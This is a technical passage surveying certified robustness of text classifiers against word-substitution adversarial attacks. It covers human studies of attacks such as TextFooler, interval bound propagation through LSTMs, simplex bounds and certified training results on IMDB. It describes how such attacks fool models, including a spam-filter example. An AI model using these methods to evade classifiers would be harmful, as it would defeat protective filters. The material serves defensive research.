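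Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object that people may call two texts similar because they differ in only a few words. They instead asked people how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4, which means "agree". One successful TextFooler attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

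*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) highlighted a single replaced word in its context, and the ratings fell further. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid if all its replacements pass. If each replacement passes independently with probability $q$, an attack with $i$ replacements is valid with probability $q^i$. For $q = 0.24$, this is 5.8% with two replacements and 1.4% with three. Averaged over the numbers of words the attacks changed, this makes about 4% of TextFooler's successes valid. Replacements in one text are not really independent, but Hauser and colleagues think the true share is probably even lower.

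A certificate, however, requires the correct label to stay the same, and a negative review can lose much of its meaning and still be negative. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label original and altered reviews of at most 50 words as positive or negative. The table shows seven of the nine attacks they tested. The genetic attack is the faster version by Jia and colleagues.

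| Attack | Source of replacements | Reader's label matches the dataset | Reader suspects a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | sememes | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
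| *Unaltered reviews* | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

With two classes, guessing would give 50%, so readers could hardly recover the label after BAE or CLARE. Counter-fitted vectors preserved labels best. The 4.6-point difference between the genetic attack and the unaltered reviews is not statistically significant, but about 210 readings per attack are too few to rule out a real difference of that size. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no link between the number of changed words and the share of matching labels, so labels did not show the steep compounding that Hauser and colleagues calculate for meaning.

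These averages come from successful attacks, which can make the lists look worse than they are. If a replacement changes a text's sentiment, a good classifier changes its prediction, which counts as a successful attack. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym substitution. The substitution preserved the sentiment of 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the altered texts that the search had identified as vulnerable.

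However, if even one combination of replacements changes a text's correct label, a perfectly accurate classifier cannot be certified on that text. The relevant figure is the share of texts whose lists allow no such combination, which none of these studies measured.

Automatic filters can only partly replace human readers. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against synonyms in a wrong sense. It scored below chance, at 0.433, against other forms of the same word, so a stricter threshold favours replacements such as "films" for "film". These are often ungrammatical but rarely affect the label.

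When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The attacks that still succeeded were more convincing. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive, although the sentence is still negative about the film.

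### Replacements that should change the answer

Replacement lists must be stricter for question classification than for sentiment, because a single word often decides a question's class. Changing "What sank the Titanic?" to "Who sank the Titanic?" changes the expected answer from a thing to a person. If "who" is on the list for "what", the certificate can hold only if the classifier gives both questions the same class, which is wrong for one of them. But "which" can replace "what" in "What city lies on the Danube?", so removing all question words from the lists would also exclude valid replacements.

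Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of swapping "why" and "wherefore" when the task is to separate modern from early modern English. A list of replacements made for the six coarse question classes therefore needs to be checked again before it is used for the 50 fine ones.

A bad list also distorts comparisons between classifiers. If the list allows "country" to replace "city" under the fine classes, a classifier that confuses the two words can get a higher certified accuracy than one that tells them apart.

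Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a text "obstinate" if a small change alters the correct label but not the prediction. In one of their examples, a BERT model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. After "difference" became "sameness" in one of two questions about analog and digital systems, the model still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

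They then measured whether training against synonym replacements makes this worse. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced words with listed synonyms. The other replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the success rates against BERT.

| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
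|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With random synonym replacements | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With both synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

For RoBERTa, a related model, synonym training raised the antonym attack's success rate from 55.9% to 67.2%. Part of the increase may come from the synonym lists, which Chen and colleagues took from GloVe vectors. These vectors can place opposites close together, so the training may have taught the models to ignore some antonyms. An antonym also doesn't always change the correct label, so not every successful attack is a model error. The results are still a good reason to publish a second list of replacements that must change the prediction.

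### Attackers who use other words

An attacker can use replacements that are not on the defender's list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls it unrealistic to assume that defenders know how the attacker finds synonyms. Attackers may choose from up to 50 synonyms per word, generate replacements with BERT or misspell words. A misspelling such as "terrib1e" would probably be outside the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues' review classifiers, which would then delete the word, and the certificate does not cover that change.

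One option is to lengthen the lists of allowed replacements. With 50 alternatives per word instead of eight, five positions allow 345 million texts instead of 59,049, but the extra words are further in meaning from the original and so more likely to change the correct label. Another option is to drop the lists and certify against any replacement at a limited number of positions, which Zeng and colleagues do by masking random words. That includes replacing "city" with "country" or "what" with "who". When such a replacement changes a question's correct label, a classifier that labels both versions correctly can't have this certificate for either, even with a limit of one word.

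The objection is decisive if the certificate is meant to stop a determined attacker, because someone trying to get spam past a filter can use any replacement the recipient will understand, whether or not a linguist would accept it as a synonym. The objection has much less force if the certificate is a test of consistency, because it is then useful to know that the prediction is the same for all of these texts, whether or not an attacker would choose them.

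### What word lists leave out

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that robustness to word replacement is too narrow a notion for language, however good the replacement lists are. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" may handle "the film was nice" but may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller". Replacing individual words cannot produce that paraphrase, because it has a different structure.

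They propose defining robustness by linguistic rules instead. A rule generates new texts with known labels, for example by negating a statement, and the label may change along with the text. A model with accuracy $p$ on the task is robust to a rule if its expected accuracy on the generated texts is at least $p - \tau$, for a small tolerance $\tau$. Unlike a certificate, this definition allows the model to misclassify some of the generated texts.

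La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether the usual kind of robustness helps with negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. They trained networks with interval bounds on small boxes around the word vectors, and the results were mostly no better than with standard training. On their own test sentences with mixed sentiment, the accuracy of fully connected networks fell from 47% to below 30%. On negation, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose from 38% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

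The experiment did not include LSTMs, and it is only indirect evidence about word lists because the training used fixed-size boxes. It does support the narrower point that these abilities don't come as a by-product. Jia and colleagues describe robustness to word replacements as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language, but it is necessary only if the replacements on the list keep the label.

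The two approaches can be combined. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska generate test sentences from templates with slots for words, such as the type of film and an adjective. A template with three slots and ten words for each produces 1,000 sentences. One can run the classifier on all of them, and if every answer is correct, this gives a guarantee for that template without computing any bounds.

### When checking every text is enough

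The same direct check works for short word lists. The number of texts in the perturbation set is the product of the list lengths, counting the original word in each list. If $n$ positions have eight alternatives each, there are $9^n$ texts. The times below assume a classifier that processes 10,000 texts per second.

| Perturbation set | Texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 positions, 8 alternatives each | 59,049 | 6 seconds |
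| 10 positions, 8 alternatives each | 3.5 billion | 4 days |
| Median film review in Jia and colleagues' data | $10^{31}$ | $3 \times 10^{19}$ years |

An LSTM that reads from left to right can save some of this work, because texts with the same beginning share states up to the first difference. For a text of five words with eight alternatives each, processing every version separately takes 295,245 LSTM steps. Storing the shared states reduces this to 66,429, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

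Shorter lists of replacements help much more. Ten positions with two alternatives each also give 59,049 texts. For a typical TREC question of ten words, someone could pick two replacements per word by hand, check them against the question's class and test every combination in seconds, and the result would be exact. Enumeration also allows filtering by whole sentences instead of single words, so a combination like "how the am it" need not count against the classifier.

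Even with careful lists of replacements, film reviews have too many versions to check one by one. The median is $10^{31}$ versions, roughly what 32 positions with eight alternatives each would produce, and the maximum is $10^{271}$. Even with only one alternative per position, 100 positions would allow about $10^{30}$ texts, so a certificate for a long review has to bound the classifier's output over all combinations at once.

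## Bounding the classifier over every combination of allowed words

Even when there are too many combinations of substitutions to check individually, each position has only a few allowed words. A verifier can therefore enclose the word vectors at each position in a simple region and compute a lower bound on the margin over all the regions at once. How much it can prove depends on the shape of the regions and how it propagates them through the network.

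### The box and the convex hull

Let $e(v)$ be the vector of word $v$. The box around the substitution set $S(x,k)$ at position $k$ spans, in each coordinate $j$, the interval from

$$ l_j = \min_{v \in S(x,k)} e(v)_j \quad \text{to} \quad u_j = \max_{v \in S(x,k)} e(v)_j. $$

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains the vectors. As Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) write it in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, it consists of all weighted averages of the listed words:

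$$ \Big\{ \sum_{v \in S(x,k)} \lambda_v\, e(v) \;:\; \lambda_v \ge 0,\; \sum_v \lambda_v = 1 \Big\}. $$

Both regions contain every listed word. The box does because no word's coordinate can lie below the minimum or above the maximum. The hull does because a weight of 1 on any one word and 0 on all the others gives that word's own vector.

Let $R_k$ be the region chosen at position $k$. An allowed text takes one word from each list, so its sequence of vectors lies in $R_1 \times \dots \times R_m$. A positive lower bound on the margin over that product therefore proves the certificate.

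The three acceptable words for "Which city lies on the Danube?" show how much the shape matters. The table also includes the smallest ball around "city" that contains "town".

| Region | Area | Contains "country" | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three words alone | 0 | no | 0.05 |
| Convex hull | 0.04 | no | 0.05 |
| Box | 0.18 | no | −0.05 |
| Ball of radius 0.632 | 1.26 | yes | −0.04 |

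The hull is the triangle with corners at "city", "town" and "village". The lowest score in the hull equals the lowest score among the allowed words, so the hull is enough to prove the certificate. The box fails, as before, because of its corner at (0.7, 0.6), where there is no word. The ball also fails, and it is the only one of these regions that contains "country".

The hull always lies inside the box, because an average of numbers between $l_j$ and $u_j$ is also between them. The difference grows with the number of coordinates. In a 300-dimensional space, the hull of nine word vectors has at most eight dimensions. Their box can extend in all 300 and have $2^{300}$ corners, at most nine of which are words.

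Even the hull contains points that match no word, and a nonlinear classifier can misclassify them. Suppose the score were $(x^{(1)} - 0.85)^2 - 0.001$. It is positive for all three words, but halfway between "city" and "village" it is −0.001. A method that has to cover the whole hull could not certify this classifier, even with exact bounds.

Dong and colleagues use the hull to train the classifier rather than to prove it robust. They use gradients to search the hull for the most damaging mixture of words, with a penalty that favours mixtures dominated by a single word.

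### Evaluating linear bounds word by word

A linear function always reaches its minimum over a hull at one of the words. For any weighted average,

$$ w \cdot \sum_v \lambda_v e(v) + d \;=\; \sum_v \lambda_v \big( w \cdot e(v) + d \big) \;\ge\; \min_v \big( w \cdot e(v) + d \big), $$

where the equality holds because the weights add up to 1. There is thus no need to construct the hull. Evaluating the function at each listed word gives the exact minimum over the hull and over the words themselves.

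This makes it easy to adapt POPQORN's kind of linear bound to word lists. Suppose the backward substitution has produced a lower bound on the margin of the form $\sum_k w_k \cdot x'_k + d$. For a ball, the next step is Hölder's inequality. For lists in which every position may change, it is

$$ \min_{x' \in S(x)} \Big( \sum_{k=1}^m w_k \cdot x'_k + d \Big) \;=\; d + \sum_{k=1}^m \min_{v \in S(x,k)} w_k \cdot e(v). $$

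The adversary chooses each word independently, so the minimum splits into one minimum per position. For 32 replaceable words with eight alternatives each, computing these minimums takes only 288 products of a weight vector with a word vector.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, evaluate linear bounds over lists of synonyms in this way and also limit the number of replaced words. Their software derives the bounds automatically for any network built from supported operations, so nobody has to derive them by hand for each new architecture.

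Replacing the last step works only if the ranges used to compute the planes around the gate products also cover the listed words, because the planes are valid only over those ranges. If the ranges come from a small ball that leaves out "town", the planes may be wrong at "town", and so the certificate may be wrong too.

### Interval rules for each operation

Interval bound propagation computes such ranges efficiently. It starts from the box at each position and replaces every operation in the network with a rule that turns input intervals into an output interval. Jia and colleagues took the rules for affine layers and activation functions from earlier work on images, and derived the rules for products and softmax, which LSTMs and attention need.

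**Affine layers.** An affine layer computes $Wz + b$ with fixed $W$ and $b$. To find the lowest output, take the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. An equivalent and convenient form uses the center $\mu = (l+u)/2$ and the radius $r = (u-l)/2$ of the input box:

$$ \mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r, $$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The output lies between $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$.

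Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, so their lowest and highest values on an input interval $[l, u]$ are at its ends. The output interval is $[\sigma(l), \sigma(u)]$ for sigmoid and $[\tanh(l), \tanh(u)]$ for tanh.

**Products.** If $z_1$ lies in $[l_1, u_1]$ and $z_2$ in $[l_2, u_2]$, the extremes of $z_1 z_2$ are among the four corner values

$$ l_1 l_2, \quad l_1 u_2, \quad u_1 l_2, \quad u_1 u_2. $$

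The product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so its minimum and maximum occur where both factors are at an end of their intervals. When an interval contains negative numbers, we need to check all four combinations of ends. For example, with $z_1$ in [0.5, 0.8] and $z_2$ in [−1, 2], the lowest product is 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, which combines the upper end of $z_1$ with the lower end of $z_2$.

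**Softmax.** Attention uses softmax to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of word $c$ is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all others are as low as possible:

$$ \text{upper bound} = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{l_j}}, \qquad \text{lower bound} = \frac{e^{l_c}}{e^{l_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{u_j}}. $$

Large scores can overflow a computer's number format, so Jia and colleagues compute the logarithms of these bounds.

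Each rule gives the exact range of a single output when its inputs can vary independently within their intervals. The bounds become loose when rules are chained, because each rule treats its inputs as independent even if earlier operations have made them dependent. For instance, if two attention scores each lie between 0 and 1, each softmax weight lies between 0.269 and 0.731. These intervals allow both weights to be 0.731 at once, although the weights always add up to 1. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) optimizes over whole attention patterns instead of bounding one operation at a time.

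Intervals are still widely used despite this slack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that all recent leading methods for training certifiable networks have intervals at their core, though most of this work is on image classifiers.

### One LSTM step in numbers

Suppose an LSTM with a single unit has reached the word "city" and every earlier word is fixed. The previous cell state is 0.1, and the constants below already include the contribution of the previous hidden state. Let the four pre-activations be

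$$
\begin{aligned}
y^i &= x^{(1)} + x^{(2)}, & y^f &= 2x^{(2)},\\
y^g &= 2x^{(1)} - 2x^{(2)} - 0.3, & y^o &= x^{(1)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The cell gate's pre-activation is twice the toy classifier's score, so it is positive for all three words.

The box around "city", "town" and "village" has its center at (0.85, 0.3) and radii of 0.15 and 0.3. For the cell gate, the affine rule gives a center of 1.7 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8 and a radius of 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. The pre-activation therefore lies in [−0.1, 1.7], and the gate lies in [−0.100, 0.935]. The same method gives [0.668, 0.832] for the input gate.

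The product of these two gates has the corner values −0.067, 0.625, −0.083 and 0.778, so its interval is [−0.083, 0.778]. The lowest value comes from the highest input gate because the cell gate's lower bound is negative. The forget gate is between 0.5 and 0.769, so its product with the old cell state of 0.1 is between 0.050 and 0.077. Adding the two intervals gives a new cell state in [−0.033, 0.855]. Applying tanh and multiplying by the output gate gives a hidden state in [−0.024, 0.507].

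The first column of the table lists these intervals. The second lists the intervals computed from a tighter range for each pre-activation, which runs from its lowest to its highest value over the three words. The third gives the true range over the three words.

| Quantity | From the box | Pre-activations word by word | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.668 to 0.832 | 0.731 to 0.802 | 0.731 to 0.802 |
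| Forget gate | 0.500 to 0.769 | 0.500 to 0.769 | 0.500 to 0.769 |
| Cell gate | −0.100 to 0.935 | 0.100 to 0.935 | 0.100 to 0.935 |
| Output gate | 0.668 to 0.731 | 0.668 to 0.731 | 0.668 to 0.731 |
| Input gate × cell gate | −0.083 to 0.778 | 0.073 to 0.750 | 0.077 to 0.684 |
| Cell state | −0.033 to 0.855 | 0.123 to 0.827 | 0.150 to 0.734 |
| Hidden state | −0.024 to 0.507 | 0.082 to 0.496 | 0.099 to 0.457 |

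If a positive hidden state means "asks for a city", the box is too loose to certify the prediction, but the word-by-word ranges do certify it. These ranges take only a few more multiplications, and they are valid because each listed word enters the pre-activation separately. Jia and colleagues note that the box can be built after the network has processed each word separately, but must be built before the network combines several words.

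The bounds in the second column are still wider than those in the third. To reach 0.750, for example, the product rule combines the input gate of "town" with the cell gate of "city", although no single word produces both values.

From here on, the hidden and cell states are both intervals. At the next word, the affine rule bounds the hidden state's contribution to the pre-activations, and the four-corner rule bounds the product of the forget gate and the cell state. With the box's intervals and the same forget gate as before, the carried-over part of the cell state would lie between −0.025 and 0.657. The same steps repeat through the last word. A bidirectional LSTM also needs a second pass, from the last word to the first.

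The output layer is affine, so its rule yields the class scores. As with linear bounds, it is better to apply the rule directly to the difference between two scores, using the weights $W^F_y - W^F_j$.

Interval propagation takes about as long as running the network twice, once for the lower ends and once for the upper ends, with some extra work for the products. For a convolutional network trained to suit these bounds, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

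### Combining intervals with linear bounds

Xu and colleagues point out that an interval is a pair of linear bounds with zero slope. They use a small network to show how much nonzero slopes can tighten the bounds. The network has two inputs, two layers of two ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and one output. The inputs start at (0, 1), and each may move by up to 2.

| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
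|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Linear bounds, propagated backwards | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |

Linear bounds remove more than half of the slack at each end, but they require more computation. The largest part is finding the ranges for all the pre-activations, since a purely backward method has to start a new backward calculation for each one. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a hybrid, in which intervals supply the ranges and a single backward pass bounds the class scores. The hybrid requires roughly the computation of an ordinary backward pass through the network, multiplied by the number of classes. For question classification, the 50 fine classes therefore require about eight times as much computation as the six coarse ones.

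The hybrid can compute the intermediate ranges from the box, which contains every listed word, and then minimize the final linear function over the listed words alone. The slack from the box's empty corners therefore affects the bound only through the slopes and constants of the planes.

The hybrid's intervals may already be very wide by the end of a long text, and a backward pass can't tighten the loose planes that result. For an LSTM with standard training, even methods that need more computation may not help. Xu and colleagues tried intervals and two methods that used linear bounds throughout, and none of them could certify even 1% of a set of film-review sentences.

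### A simplex for a limited number of changes

The product of boxes allows every position to change at once, so it includes far too many texts when the adversary may change only a few symbols, such as one or two characters. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe the extreme case, where any character may replace any other at any position. The box at each position then has to cover the whole alphabet, and the product contains every text of the same length. This makes a useful certificate impossible, even if the adversary may replace only one character.

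Huang and colleagues therefore enclose whole texts instead of single positions. They join the symbol vectors of a text into one long vector $x$. Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ be the vectors of all texts that differ from the original in exactly one symbol. For a limit of one change, the region, which they call a simplex, is the convex hull of $x$ and these $M$ points.

For a limit of $\delta$ changes, they stretch the simplex away from $x$ by a factor of $\delta$. Its corners are $x$ itself and

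$$ z^{(m)} = x + \delta\,(p^{(m)} - x), \quad m = 1, \dots, M. $$

The stretched simplex contains every text with up to $\delta$ changes. To see why, take a text $x'$ with $q \le \delta$ changes at different positions. Its difference from $x$ is the sum of the $q$ single changes, so

$$ x' = x + \sum_{m} (p^{(m)} - x) = \Big(1 - \frac{q}{\delta}\Big)\,x + \sum_{m} \frac{1}{\delta}\, z^{(m)}, $$

where both sums run over the $q$ changes that were made. The weights are not negative and add up to 1, so $x'$ is a weighted average of the corners.

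The number of corners does not depend on $\delta$. Huang and colleagues tested film-review sentences with typing errors. A sentence had at most 206 versions with a single error, but the maximum rose to more than 1.4 million with up to three errors. The simplex replaces those 1.4 million versions with about 200 corners.

Huang and colleagues pass each corner of the simplex through the first layer, then take the lowest and highest value of each unit. Drawing a box around the simplex before this layer would lose the gain, because the box would readmit texts in which every word changes. If the layer is affine and followed by an increasing activation function, these bounds are exact for each unit, because an affine function reaches its extremes over the simplex at the corners and an increasing function preserves their order.

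Suppose a text has ten positions, and the symbol at each position is represented by a single number that is 0 and may become 1. A first-layer unit adds up the ten numbers. With one change allowed, the corners of the simplex give the unit's exact range, 0 to 1, while the box gives a range of 0 to 10.

This advantage depends on the unit combining several positions. A unit that takes input from only one position ranges from 0 to 1 either way. If the first layer consists of ten such units, the intervals after it again allow all ten numbers to be 1, so they no longer reflect the limit on the number of changes. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the intervals after the layer that pools all positions. Each change then needs its own pass through the first layers, which can take tens of thousands of passes for a long text and a large alphabet.

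Stretching can also loosen the bounds. With $\delta = 3$, one corner of the simplex in the example has a 3 at the first position, although no symbol is represented by a number above 1. A unit that reads only this position gets a range from 0 to 3, while the box gives the correct range from 0 to 1. In general, the simplex counts the most damaging single change up to $\delta$ times, even though it can happen only once. Since both bounds are sound, an implementation can compute both and keep the tighter one for each unit.

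The method does not transfer easily to an LSTM, whose gates process one word at a time, like the ten separate units above. The intervals at each step have to allow for a change in that step's word, but they don't record how many words have already changed. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on convolutional and fully connected networks.

### Transforming the word vectors before drawing the box

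The box depends on the coordinate axes, while the hull does not. A change of coordinates can therefore make the box fit better. For the toy vectors, take the difference and the sum of the two numbers as new coordinates:

| Word | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| city | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| town | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| village | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The toy score is the difference minus 0.15. In the new box, the difference is at least 0.2, so the score is at least 0.05 and the certificate holds. In the old coordinates, the new box has an area of 0.16, only slightly less than the old box's 0.18. The bound improves because the new box's sides are parallel and perpendicular to the direction in which the score changes.

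We have to compute the new coordinates before drawing the box. If we instead draw the box around the original vectors and then apply the affine rule, the lowest difference is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the score can again fall to −0.05. This happens because the box already includes the corner that matches no word, and no later transformation can remove it.

Jia and colleagues let the network learn a suitable transformation. Each pretrained vector $e^{\text{pre}}(v)$ passes through a linear layer $g$ and a ReLU before they draw the box:

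$$ e(v) = \text{ReLU}\big(g(e^{\text{pre}}(v))\big). $$

The layer is trained together with the rest of the classifier, and the training objective includes the certificate's bounds. This rewards coordinates in which the words on a list form a shape close to a box. The ReLU can also help. If a coordinate is negative for every word on a list, the ReLU sets it to zero for all of them, so the box has no width in that direction. But the classifier then can't use that coordinate to tell those words apart.

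To check the effect, Jia and colleagues measured the average width of the box around each word and its neighbours, dividing each coordinate's width by that coordinate's standard deviation over the vocabulary to correct for scale. In a convolutional network trained for certification, the box was narrower than with the original vectors for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with only 54.5% under standard training, so most of the benefit comes from the training objective rather than the extra layer itself. Without the layer, or with the box drawn before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews, compared with 72.5% for the full method.

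An LSTM can get part of this benefit without a learned layer. Computing the pre-activations word by word gives the exact range of each word's contribution in any coordinates, so rotating the vectors would not change that range. A learned transformation can still help by moving the words on a list closer together, which narrows the true ranges of the gates. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they switched to counter-fitted vectors, which keep synonyms close. The number of texts they could certify rose by up to 33.2%, even for a network with standard training.

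## Training the classifier so that the bounds stay tight

Jia and colleagues used 1,000 film reviews to test an LSTM with standard training, and interval bounds certified none of the reviews. Standard training rewards correct predictions on the original texts and does nothing to keep the network's intervals narrow. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss, which favours weights that are easy to certify.

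### A loss that includes the worst case

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Let $f$ be the loss on the original text and $u$ an upper bound on the loss over its whole perturbation set. To get $u$, interval propagation computes the lowest and highest possible score of each class. The loss formula then takes the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. Jia and colleagues minimize a mixture of the two:

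$$ (1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1. $$

The interval rules consist of ordinary network operations, so gradient descent can reduce $u$ in the same way as $f$.

The toy example shows the effect of $\kappa$. For two classes and a score $s$ that should be positive, the usual loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. The table compares the original toy classifier with an alternative that uses only the first coordinate. The bound holds everywhere in the box around "city", "town" and "village".

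| Score | Loss on "city" | Bound on the worst loss | Mixture, $\kappa = 0.5$ | Mixture, $\kappa = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{(1)} - x^{(2)} - 0.15$ | 0.356 | 0.718 | 0.537 | 0.646 |
| $1.15 - x^{(1)}$ | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.621 |

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the original classifier has the lower loss, although its certificate fails. The alternative has the lower loss with $\kappa = 0.8$, the value Jia and colleagues used for film reviews. Its certificate holds because its score is at least 0.15 everywhere in the box, but the classifier is less confident about "city" itself.

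In an LSTM, training can narrow the intervals by pushing the gates towards 0 or 1. Suppose the cell state is 1.0 and the next word is so uncertain that the cell gate could be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the input and forget gates both range from 0.4 to 0.6, the new cell state lies between −0.2 and 1.2, so its sign is uncertain after one word. If the input gate stays below 0.01 and the forget gate above 0.99, the cell state still lies between 0.84 and 1.08 after eight such words.

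Bounds on several class scores make the loss stricter than the certificate requires. Suppose the correct class scores at least 2 and every other class at most 1. The certificate then holds for any number of classes, but $u$ is 0.31 with two classes, 1.04 with six and 2.95 with 50. With the 50 fine question classes, training would therefore keep pushing the scores apart long after the certificate held.

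### Widening the box gradually

Early in training, the full box can make the bounds too loose to give useful guidance. Jia and colleagues therefore start with a smaller one. If $x_j$ is a coordinate of the original word vector and $[l_j, u_j]$ the full interval, training uses

$$ \big[\, x_j - \epsilon\,(x_j - l_j),\;\; x_j + \epsilon\,(u_j - x_j) \,\big], $$

where $\epsilon$ grows from 0 to 1. In this formula, $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the box rather than a radius. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the box around "city" spans 0.85 to 1.0 and 0.0 to 0.3. The original toy classifier scores at least 0.40 there, so it passes at half size and fails only later.

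For the LSTM, both $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ rise over the first 20 passes through the training data. Training then continues with the full box and $\kappa = 0.8$, and certified accuracy on a separate set of development reviews determines when it stops. Jia and colleagues apply the language-model filter only at test time, so the boxes in training cover all of a word's neighbours. The network therefore trains against at least as many replacements as the certificate must cover.

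They also tried skipping either ramp. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors and ignores their order.

| Schedule | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise gradually | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full box from the start | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Full $\kappa$ from the start | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
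| Both full from the start | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

The convolutional network lost 5 points and the LSTM lost 19 when training started with the full box. However, the LSTM lost almost nothing when $\kappa$ was also at its full value from the start. It did badly when training began with the ordinary loss and then phased in the penalty for full-sized boxes. One plausible reason is that the early passes lead to weights with very wide intervals, which later training cannot easily correct. Raising $\kappa$ gradually did not help any of the three networks.

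For the convolutional network, the learned transformation of the word vectors mattered more than the schedule. Leaving out the transformation lowered the network's score by at least 20 points.

### Certified accuracy on film reviews

Jia and colleagues used the IMDB collection, which has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews. They compared certified training with standard training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training review. In each range below, the lower figure is certified accuracy and the upper figure is accuracy under the genetic attack, on 1,000 test reviews.

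| Network | Standard training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.8–9.6% | 3.5–34.6% | 68.9–70.5% |
| Convolutional | 0.1–7.9% | 0.3–35.2% | 74.2–75.0% |
| LSTM | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–33.0% | 63.0–64.7% |

Certified training tightened the bounds and also raised both ends of the range. Even the lowest certified accuracy in the last column, 63.0%, is far above the highest accuracy under attack in the other two columns.

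The size of the perturbation set limits data augmentation, because four copies are a negligible sample of $10^{31}$ versions. Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 copies per review for the convolutional network, but the network still did not reach high accuracy under attack.

Augmentation looks much better on short texts. On SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the adversary could change only the second sentence. A bag-of-words network reached 68.5% accuracy under attack with augmentation and 75.0% with certified training. The certified accuracies were 7.7% and 72.7%, so certified training is still much better for someone who needs a proof.

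Certified training also changed the kind of errors that remained. Jia and colleagues examined reviews that a convolutional network classified correctly until the genetic attack altered them. Before the attack, the network with standard training was more than 70% confident in the correct class for 92% of these reviews, compared with 14% for the network with certified training. After certified training, almost all successful attacks changed only a couple of words.

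### Why the LSTM does worse

The LSTM's certified accuracy is 11 points below the convolutional network's and 6 points below the bag-of-words network's, even though the bag-of-words network ignores word order. The slack that builds up in the bounds over the LSTM's steps can explain at most 1.7 points of either gap at test time, because the LSTM classified only 64.7% of the reviews correctly under the genetic attack. The rest must come from what the LSTM learned. Loose bounds may still be the cause, since they also make the training signal worse.

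A synthetic test shows that length alone does not rule out certification. Jia and colleagues generated sequences of three to ten words and trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words were the same. The adversary could replace each word in between with any other in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, so it had learned to retain the first word across up to eight arbitrary words.

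That result required 300 units and 50 passes of standard training before adding the bounds to the loss. Without those initial passes, training got stuck in poor solutions. The IMDB schedules suggest the opposite, so a schedule that works well for one task may not suit another.

The test is also easier than real classification because the LSTM could ignore every word that the adversary was allowed to change, for example by keeping its input gate near zero. In a film review, the replaceable words include the ones that express the opinion, so the classifier needs them. Many TREC questions are no longer than these sequences, but their replaceable words can also matter, as when "city" shows what type of answer the question asks for.

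### What certified training costs in clean accuracy

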